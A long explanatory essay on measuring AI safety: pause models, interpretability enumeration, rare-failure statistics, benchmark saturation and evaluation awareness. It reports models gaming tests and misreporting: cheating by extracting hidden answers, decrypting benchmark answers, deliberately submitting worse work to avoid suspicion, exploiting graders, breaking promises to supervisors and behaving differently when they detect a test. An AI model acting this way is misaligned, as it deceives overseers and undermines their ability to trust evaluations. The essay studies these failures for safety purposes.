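The pause in this plan works by building up protection before more capable models arrive. It does not leave a fixed population, because those models still arrive afterwards at the usual pace.

The effect of a pause depends on its timing. The benefit of a month's pause is the later hazard it removes minus the hazard of running the current model for another month. With safety research at its usual share of computing power, a pause lowers the total danger if it comes early but raises it from about month 16, when the current model is already very dangerous and little development remains for the pause to make safer. Late pauses look better if the danger continues after the final model arrives, because the safety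 knowledge gained then reduces that danger too. If safety research achieves nothing, limiting capability research so that development takes 30 months instead of 18 raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models are in use for longer.

Gan's state hazard depends only on the AI model's capability and the stock of safety knowledge. It does not rise with new users, better elicitation or larger groups of agents, so Gan's model leaves out most of what would keep growing during a pause. This omission may not matter much for an early pause. In the version of the model that Gan uses to set the productivity of safety research, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.018 to the cumulative hazard during the wait and removes 0.89 later. Even if growing use made the hazard during the wait ten times as high, the pause would add only 0.18.

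### When safety knowledge goes out of date

The results depend more heavily on the assumption that knowledge gained from one model protects all its successors. Gan relaxes this by letting knowledge lose value as capability rises. If capability increases by ΔF, the share of the old knowledge that remains useful is

e^(−d × ΔF)

where d sets the rate of loss and the whole period counts as a capability gain of 1. With d = 0 nothing is lost, and with d = ln 2 half is lost by the end.

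A 12-month pause at the start, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent if all the knowledge lasts, but only to about 31 per cent if half is lost. With that loss, spending the first year on safety research and then following the old schedule is also no longer enough to keep both promises at the assumed productivity.

Loss of knowledge can be a reason to pause later, when the models available for study are closer to the most dangerous ones. If half the knowledge is lost and safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, the best time to start a pause moves to month 9. The chance of catastrophe is then 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for an immediate pause. Neither pause would keep the hazard below the ceiling. An immediate pause would need to last 35.5 months to do so, almost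 three times as long as the deadline allows.

### Which of the numbers are measurements

As Gan says, almost none of his inputs are measurements. Most come from judgements in a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the period at full speed | 18 months | Judgement |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Judgement |
| Chance of catastrophe under a regime of risk caps | 40% | Judgement |
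| Longest acceptable delay | 12 months | Judgement of when a rival would catch up |
| Hazard removed by a month of ordinary safety research | 8.3% | Calculated from the 75% and 40% |
| Monthly ceiling | 0.0492 | Set so that obeying it uses up the 12 months |
| Growth in computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Assumption, in line with the past trend in training compute |
| Split between state and step hazard at full speed | Half each | Assumption |

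The productivity of safety research, on which everything else depends, therefore comes from the AI Futures Project's opinion of how much a set of rules would help. Gan treats those rules as equivalent to a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research must be for the pause to lower the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. If the AI Futures Project had judged that the rules would lower the risk only to 60 per cent, the same equations and ceiling would give a minimum of more than 31 months instead of 17, and the two promises would be incompatible.

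Other forecasters put the chance of catastrophe far below 75 per cent. Using a lower estimate would not change the 17-month figure, because Gan would lower the ceiling in proportion. The model is useful for showing which quantities matter and how they interact, but it does not forecast how long safety research needs.

### If progress stalls and transformative AI is decades away

Progress might also stop because researchers run out of ideas, money or computing power. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, could then be decades away. But Amodei says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build its successors. Still, a stall would have advantages over a pause, because nobody would have to negotiate or enforce it, and weaker developers who caught up would presumably run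 into the same obstacles.

In the example, 20 years with no new hazards would be enough to find practically all of the 200. If new uses and new combinations of agents added 20 hazards a year, 40 would remain undiscovered however long the stall lasted. If those yearly additions also halved every five years, only three or four would remain undiscovered after 20 years. Whether a long stall would fix the population therefore depends on the kinds of growth with no clear upper limit, chiefly new uses.

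The remaining hazards matter more the longer the wait. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, as before, 200 undiscovered hazards create a 45 per cent chance of catastrophe over 30 years, and 40 create an 11 per cent chance.

A long stall might also leave researchers less prepared for transformative AI than its length suggests. If the breakthrough came from a different kind of system, much of what they had learned about today's models might not apply to it, and Amodei's comparison with bacteria would fit the models of 2026 as well. Researchers could by then have made everyday AI very safe and still have to start much of the work over. They might get little warning, since a stall that is about to end can look the same as one that will last.

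## Whether one unchanging AI model can be searched to the end

Pauses and limits leave many models in use, and people keep giving them new tools and tasks. A search is more likely to finish if it covers a single model whose weights never change. Such a model is a fixed mathematical function, so if it always picks the most probable next word, the same input always produces the same output. The input also has a maximum length, so the full table of inputs and outputs is finite. The table is a closed population because its entries never change.

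Nobody could test a language model on every possible input. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A small research model with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens has about 7 × 10^46 possible inputs of exactly ten tokens. A computer testing a billion inputs a second since the Big Bang would have tested only about 4 × 10^26 of them. Real prompts often run to thousands of tokens. Researchers can instead study the parts inside the model, or sample its behaviour and estimate what the sample missed.

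### Listing what a model represents

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks work inside. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes how a complete list of a model's features, the concepts it represents internally, might help with safety. People would like to know that "a model will never lie", which is a claim about every possible input, but tests give averages over some set of inputs. Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests going through the features instead. If researchers had all of them and could show that none leads to deliberate deception, they would in some sense have covered all the model's behaviour. Olah calls this idea, known as enumerative safety, "vague, highly speculative".

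Searching the model for bad concepts would not be enough. A model that can follow a detective story needs some representation of lying, so finding one does not show that the model deceives its users. Researchers would have to show that this representation does not affect what the model tells its own users. To do that, they would need to know the model's circuits, the groups of connected features that carry out each step of a computation.

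Even the list of features is far from complete. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, and the leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei reported that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more.

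Those figures imply a completeness of 3 per cent at most, but both are less certain than an astronomer's count. Researchers choose how many features an autoencoder will list before they train it, and the billion is a guess. Autoencoders also find meaningful-looking features in networks with random weights, so some entries may reflect the text or the method instead of anything the model has learned. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions the strategy's assumption that a model's computation consists entirely of features. If that assumption is false, even a complete list would leave some of the computation unchecked.

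### Neurons as a list of known length

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on individual neurons too early. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and each direction is called a pole. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

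If he is right, the number of items to enumerate can be calculated rather than estimated. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 of these neurons in each, or about 1.6 million neurons and 3.3 million poles. Of those poles, 65,000 to 130,000 would not yet be understood.

Two later studies support him. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to a model's output. One neuron promotes the word "John" in text about the Gospel writer and also in text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, so it has the same effect on unrelated topics. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons.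 Given a description, another model could distinguish text that fires the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. In the range where a neuron fires strongly, activity simulated from its description could also repair 73 per cent of the restorable damage from switching it off.

Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations each time the model ran. Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9 per cent. The switched-off activity could still include a lot of rare knowledge, because loss is an average and rare knowledge hardly affects it. Suppose the average loss is 2, and some piece of knowledge matters for one token in a million. If removing it raises the loss on that token by 10, the average rises by 0.00001. A 2.9 per cent rise is 0.058, the same as the rise from losing 5,800 such pieces of knowledge. In *Lucius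 Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq says he thinks the problem is worse in larger models. He suggests that if someone destroyed 95 per cent of GPT-4's circuits, the remaining 5 per cent might still get many of the common predictions roughly right.

Larger models also have more to examine. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

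Other researchers think Cammarata's essay has given people an unrealistic picture. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch.

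The 90 per cent and 0.01 per cent figures can both be roughly right because they have different denominators. Cammarata's denominator is the number of neuron poles, and a pole counts as a success if someone can describe its main job. Hilton's denominator is everything that goes on in the model, including how the neurons work together, and 1.6 million neurons form about 1.3 trillion pairs. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Cammarata does not put much weight on his own percentage, since it depends on how weak an activation has to be before he ignores it and on what he counts as one job. The neuron findings make enumeration look more practical than it did in 2023, but describing every neuron would still fall far short of proving that the model never lies.

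### Most of which problems?

In a 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Detecting most problems is a weaker aim than listing every feature, but checking whether it has been met still requires a total number of problems, which the goal does not give.

Researchers can measure a search against a known total by planting flaws in the model themselves. In an exercise that Amodei describes, one team trained a flaw into a model, and several other teams worked out what was wrong, some using interpretability tools. With enough planted flaws, auditors could estimate how many natural ones exist. If they found 18 of 20 planted flaws and 45 natural ones, their detection rate would be 90 per cent and the natural total about 50. Astronomers use simulated asteroids in the same way. The estimate will be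 too low if natural flaws are harder to find than planted ones, which is likely when training has rewarded a model for hiding them.

The denominator could instead be every problem that anyone ever finds in the model. This is closer to what people care about, but nobody could know that total in 2027. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 paper in which Elhage and colleagues observed that people routinely discover new capabilities and problems in a large model even years after its training. Suppose a tool had detected 80 of the 100 problems known in 2027. If people found another 100 by 2030, all of which the tool had missed, its detection rate would fall from 80% to 40%.

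Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's own interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of models by taking them apart into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team has turned to work that could help safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of a model's misbehaviour and monitoring reasoning that the model does not write down. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Neither decision proves that a complete list is impossible, and the 2027 goal may not need one, but a team that investigates problems after they appear cannot know what share of them it has seen.

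### What a sample shows about what it missed

Testers who sample a model's behaviour can say something about failures that are absent from the sample. Alan Turing worked out the basic method while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose testers sample 10,000 outputs and sort the failures into types, and 50 of the outputs show a type that appears only once. If the testers shuffled the outputs and looked at the last one, it would show a type missing from all the others only if it were one of those 50. The chance of that is

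50 / 10,000 = 0.5 per cent

By Good-Turing estimation, the next output has about a 0.5% chance of showing a type of failure that the test had not recorded, which is the share of test outputs whose failure type appeared only once. Over a million uses, about 5,000 outputs would show such failures.

Testers cannot use the method to work out how many types are left. If 5,000 unseen types each occurred once in a million outputs, a sample of 10,000 outputs would catch about 50 of them, once each. It would also catch about 50 if there were 50,000 types and each occurred once in ten million outputs. In both cases, the chance that the next output shows a new type is 0.5 per cent, even though the second case has ten times as many types. Testers can therefore know how fast new failures will turn up without knowing the total number of types, but the rate does not measure how serious those failures will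 be.

If the test finds no failures at all, statisticians use the rule of three. A failure with probability p stays out of n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

p ≈ 3 / n

Ten thousand trials without a failure rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any failure rate above 0.03 per cent. A rate just below that would still mean nearly 300,000 failures in a billion uses. To lower the limit to one failure per billion uses, testers would need three billion trials without a failure. They would also need a reliable way to recognise failures, because a checker that detects only half of them doubles the limit.

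### Failures too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for ways to get better estimates from the same number of trials. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words. They first ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input to measure how often it produced particular tokens. Then they picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs. With that many runs, ordinary sampling would almost always find nothing, so it could not distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20.

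Their more successful approach, importance sampling, changes the inputs so that the rare output becomes common, then corrects for the change. If an input is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one, each time it produces the output counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. In symbols, where p(x) is the original probability of an input and q(x) is the new one,

estimate = average of p(x)/q(x), counting zero whenever the output does not occur

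The other approach extrapolates from the model's internal activity. One version splits the model's final internal state on each input into two parts and assumes the parts vary independently. It then combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Finally, it counts how many artificial samples would produce the output.

Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling usually gave the better estimates. But importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the output, so it would probably report zero for a behaviour that appears only after a secret password. Extrapolation needs no such example, which is why Wu and Hilton remain interested in it, though its accuracy depends on the assumption of independence. The experiments were also far from a search for real harms, since the models were tiny, the inputs were mostly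 gibberish, and the behaviour was a single token.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues at Anthropic studied more realistic failures, including help with dangerous chemistry. They estimated each test query's probability of producing the behaviour, even when it was tiny. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, so they could extrapolate from a small test to a deployment with up to 1,000 times as many queries. These forecasts help a developer decide whether a model is ready for release, but they assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

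### Users and attackers choose the inputs

Real use seldom matches the mix of prompts used in testing. Suppose a model fails on half of all questions about some obscure piece of equipment, and such questions make up one in 500,000 of the test prompts. Its measured failure rate from this cause is one in a million. If a company then builds a repair service on the model, and those questions become 1 per cent of all use, the rate rises to 0.5 per cent, or 5,000 times as high, even though the model has not changed.

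Attackers cause a larger shift because they look for prompts that make the model fail. Even if ordinary users would meet a failure only once in a trillion prompts, that rarity doesn't protect against someone who can work out the prompt or copy it from a website. Testers sample attacks and report an attack success rate, the fraction that get the model to do something it should refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rate is an estimate that depends on the harmful goals chosen, the definition of success and the conditions of the attack. Two teams can therefore get 5 per cent and 60 per cent for the same model without either making a mistake.

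Even one team's figure can be ambiguous. A success rate of 10 per cent per attempt could mean that every prompt works one time in ten. An attacker with 50 attempts would then have a 99.5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. It could also mean that one prompt in ten always works and the rest never do, in which case repeating a failed prompt would not help.

Searching inside a model can catch some of what sampling misses. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a model could do well on a behavioural test and still contain the knowledge the test was meant to detect. Examining neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had trained into models and hidden.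 But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Proofs that cover every input

Formal verification avoids the problem of unrepresentative samples by proving that a statement holds for every input in some range, including any that an attacker might choose. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues applied it to neural networks that advise drones on how to avoid other aircraft. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. The researchers proved for dozens of these networks that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never reports that the way is clear. They also found an input that made one network break a rule it was meant to follow.

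Each neuron in these networks is either on or off, which gives 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, possible combinations. The software can exclude huge groups of combinations at once, but the work can still grow extremely fast with the size of the network. Researchers have handled larger networks by proving less about them. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified an image classifier with about 25 million parameters. Their method adds random noise to an image many times and takes a majority vote of the answers. For 49 per cent of the test images, they could guarantee with high statistical confidence that the answer was right and would stay the same under any change to the pixels below a set size. These guarantees don't extend to other photographs.

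Size is only part of the difficulty with language models. A proof needs a precise statement, and nobody has a formula that separates harmful text from harmless text. Wu and Hilton could study "never outputs this token" because it is precise, but a developer could prove thousands of statements like that without showing that the model never helps someone poison another person.

### The same output in different settings

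The text of a model's output isn't always enough to tell whether it is harmful, because harm also depends on the setting. A command that deletes a folder does no damage on a test machine but could be a disaster on a hospital's main server. If the person asking about a medicine leaves out the patient's age, the model may give a correct adult dose that could kill a child. A model can write the same paragraph about a local politician for a student's essay or for 50,000 fake accounts. A complete table of the model's inputs and outputs would be identical in each pair of cases, so someone who had read all of it still could not mark every harmful entry.

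The model's outputs are therefore a closed population, but the harms it can cause are not, since people keep connecting it to new tools and using it for new purposes. Elicitation adds further possible harms by drawing out abilities that the developer never saw in testing. Mozilla's argument that Firefox's faults are finite also assumes a particular setting, because a software fault counts as a vulnerability only if an attacker can reach it and gain something by it. The drone networks were easier to verify partly because their setting was as fixed as their weights. They had five measured inputs and one task, and the engineers could define a dangerous answer beforehand.

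## Whether tests and fixes for one model still work on the next

Developers soon replace each model, however thoroughly they have searched it for failures. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Whether people can manage a growing number of failure modes therefore depends largely on how much the tests and fixes for one model still protect its successors.

Suppose every new model has 1,000 failure modes, and researchers can deal with 200 of them before the next model arrives. If a share c of the existing protection carries over each time, the number they have covered climbs towards

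200 / (1 − c)

If nothing carries over, they never have more than 200 covered. If half carries over, they approach 400. At 90 per cent, they cover all 1,000 by the seventh model. In this invented example, they can cover everything only if more than 80 per cent carries over. Gan's model of pauses depends on an assumption about how much safety knowledge lasts, and Carlsmith's safety range is easier to extend if most of it does. The record of recent models gives some evidence of how much carries over, but only where the tests themselves still work.

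### How long a benchmark lasts

Benchmark saturation is the point at which the best models score so high on a test that it no longer tells them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured it for 60 text benchmarks. They took the top five scores on each, divided the gap between first and fifth by the statistical error in that gap, and called the result R. Their saturation index is

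index = e^(−R²)

The measure is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. It was 0.7 or more, which counts as high, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks. The share was 42.9 per cent for benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5 per cent for those more than five years old, a difference not statistically significant. Many tests evidently stop distinguishing the best models within two years, while some last much longer.

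The figure of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues count questions. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n. If the top five models score between 92 and 95 per cent on 1,000 questions, the index is about 0.79, but it would be 0.0006 if all 1,000 questions counted. When the team counted every question, only 18 per cent of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation classes. The ranking barely changed, so the study is more reliable on which benchmarks are most saturated than on how many are saturated.

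Keeping the questions secret did not seem to prevent saturation, though only four of the benchmarks were private. Benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation better than others of comparable age. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can also be good news, because when every leading model passes a valid test, models may have mastered the task. Such a test is still useful in safety work, because developers can use it to detect whether a later model has lost that ability.

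### Measuring by the length of the task

METR's measure of task length has no built-in maximum score. METR times human experts on each task, then fits a curve showing how an AI model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. METR can extend the range by adding longer tasks, but people then have to complete them or estimate how long they would take.

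In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its test set from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the wide interval to near-saturation. When a model succeeds at most of the tasks, a handful of long ones determine where the curve crosses 50 per cent. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in mid-January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, but by early March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. In May, a little over three months after enlarging the set, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

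METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same tools. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores the runs in which it cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
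| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It used other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

The trend has held up better than the individual measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in human completion times to the calculation. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026)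 found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

In November, METR replaced the range that was no longer useful with tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. The full title of METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one of the new tasks, in which models design evaluations for METR's researchers to judge. The researchers found none of the designs useful. Models could still score much higher on tests like this, but people have to mark the results, so the tests are slow to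 run on every new model.

Once models solve nearly everything in a set of tests, an estimate of their ability depends on harder tests that nobody has built. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. Ten of the benchmarks used were saturated, so the calculation adds imaginary harder ones on which the model scores zero. With three of these, set at 4, 8 and 16 hours, the estimated horizon is 43 minutes, with an interval from 10 minutes to about 5 hours.

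### Joining tests into one scale

A combined scale can outlast the tests that it consists of. The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined index, places models and benchmarks on the same line. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a, and the fit chooses all of them so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

On a benchmark with difficulty 0 and steepness 1, a model of capability 3 scores 95 per cent and a model of capability 6 scores 99.8 per cent, so the test hardly separates them. On a benchmark with difficulty 5 and the same steepness, they score 12 and 73 per cent. As long as some models have taken both tests, the fit can link the two and put scores from 2023 and 2026 on one scale.

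This lets researchers see changes of pace that no single benchmark could show. METR reported in November that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times) since October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Somebody still has to keep adding harder tests, because a model that scored near 100 per cent on every existing test would have no definite place on the scale. The scale also ranks models more reliably than it measures the gaps between them. It combines each model's results into one number, so it cannot show whether a particular failure has come back.

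### When models recognise the test

Even a difficult safety test can fail if the model recognises that it is being tested, because the model may then behave differently. This ability is called evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for it in six models, using a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. In every model, the classifier ranked a random test prompt above a random real one more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

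Models' awareness that they are being tested seems to be rising. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for how often a model in the company's behavioural audits internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. This happened in 43 per cent of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to near American levels within a few months.

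cheema's complaint is that Anthropic did not say which way the awareness pushed the results. The available measurements point in both directions. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, then added one line to the prompt saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating dropped from 34 to 7 per cent. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57 to 53. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative.

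OpenAI found nearly the opposite. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models handled these situations worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. This may also explain peralice's result, since the added line mentioned agent behaviour and so revealed part of the purpose.

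A passed test can therefore overstate or understate a model's risk, but understating it is the greater danger for anyone comparing generations. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real situations and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40 per cent of tests, testers see misbehaviour in 6 per cent of them. If its successor misbehaves just as often in real use but recognises 90 per cent of tests, testers see misbehaviour in only 1 per cent and could wrongly conclude that the failure has become six times rarer.

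A model's awareness that it is being tested can also ruin tests of ability. BrowseComp measures how well a model finds obscure facts on the web, and Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. One outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

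### Which failures have stayed away

Some mistakes have become rare and stayed rare. In 2021 researchers at OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, and their best system solved a little over half. GPT-4 solved 92 per cent in 2023 and Claude 3 Opus 95 per cent in 2024, and the leading models since then have not done worse. These errors faded as models became more capable, so nobody had to fix them again for each generation.

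Harmful behaviour is different, because a more capable model can also be better at it. Developers have known for years that models exploit flaws in how their work is scored, yet GPT-5.6 Sol still set METR's record for cheating in 2026. peralice concludes that Fable 5.2, which looked like a breakthrough in November, lied and exploited weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5, and that only the response to recognisable traps had changed. On peralice's set of tempting environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time, against about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5, the next best, and in most environments it hardly cheated at all. But in some runs it misreported numbers in its own code, and it exploited a flawed grader on an ordinary programming task.

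Other failures are possible only once a model is capable enough. In a case from an Anthropic safety report, a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because it reasoned that a perfect score would look suspicious. To fail in this way, a model must be able to predict what a checker would notice.

Fixes can also stop working when someone modifies the model. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan (2026) of Stanford University trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and asked them the same questions before and after. The questions covered self-interest, acceptance of human oversight and plainly harmful requests. Training on the harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, although neither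 change has anything to do with medicine.

One of the two models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, and changed noticeably only at 90 per cent. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose, in step with readings of its internal state. An operator who switched reasoning off to save money could bring out harmful behaviour that no test had detected. The study covers only two small models, which Jerry Kaplan damaged on purpose, so it doesn't show how often ordinary updates have the same effect.

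### Reward-seeking over one training run

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour a grader, usually an automated one, scores highly. A model may learn to do what its developers intend, or it may learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two are indistinguishable as long as the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believes about the grader:

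1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and another authority (users, OpenAI's leadership or European law) prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared how often each style appeared.

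If the style follows the grader's preference in both copies, the model is favouring the grader. The test sets a rival authority against the grader because a helpful model might otherwise treat the grader's preference as the users' own. To check the method, the team trained three versions of an open model to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. It was less reliable for the user-pleasing version, which slightly favoured the grader on three other sets of tasks.

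They then applied it to four stages of a capability-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's pull grew from the early stages to the late ones, while conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets, and results were mixed on the other two.

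The most striking result is about honesty. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish.

| Stage of training | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early model and multiplied them by about 68 in the late one. A second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

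These stages all come from one run on coding tasks, before any safety training, so they do not show that the models people use behave like this. The size of the effect also varies between models. When other researchers trained two open models to exploit their graders, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one and only from 2 to 15 in the other.

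Still, the result suggests how a fix could stop working. If developers train a reward-seeking model to be honest, it may learn only that graders currently reward honesty, and its behaviour could change as soon as it expects them to reward something else or expects no grading. More varied training examples may not help, because a model that correctly guesses what graders reward scores well on all of them.

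More varied training environments may make the problem worse. Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to make reward-seeking more common, because following the grader's preferences scores well in many different environments. If a model trains in 100 environments, a trick specific to one helps only there, but working out the grader's preferences can help in all of them. If the researchers are right, the training that makes each generation of models more broadly capable would also tend to bring reward-seeking back.

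### The problem list of 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), whose six authors included Amodei, Olah and Christiano, allows a longer comparison. It described five practical problems, using a cleaning robot as the running example. None has been solved, but they have fared differently.

| Problem | Example from 2016 | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The robot knocks over a vase because that is faster | Changed in form |
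| Reward hacking | It switches off its camera so that it sees no mess | Open |
| Scalable oversight | It has to learn what to throw away from a few human answers | Reduced where results are easy to check |
| Safe exploration | It tries pushing a wet mop into an electrical socket | Changed in form |
| Distributional shift | Habits learned in a factory are dangerous in an office | Reduced for ordinary inputs |

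Unlike the robot with the vase, which did not know that people care about vases, today's language models could explain why breaking one is bad. It is harder to know whether an agent in the middle of a task will respect a limit that gets in its way. METR reports that OpenAI's internal incidents with GPT-5.6 Sol included a higher rate of attempts to deceive or get round restrictions. The better behaviour that Hsu and Arnesen found in real use is somewhat reassuring.

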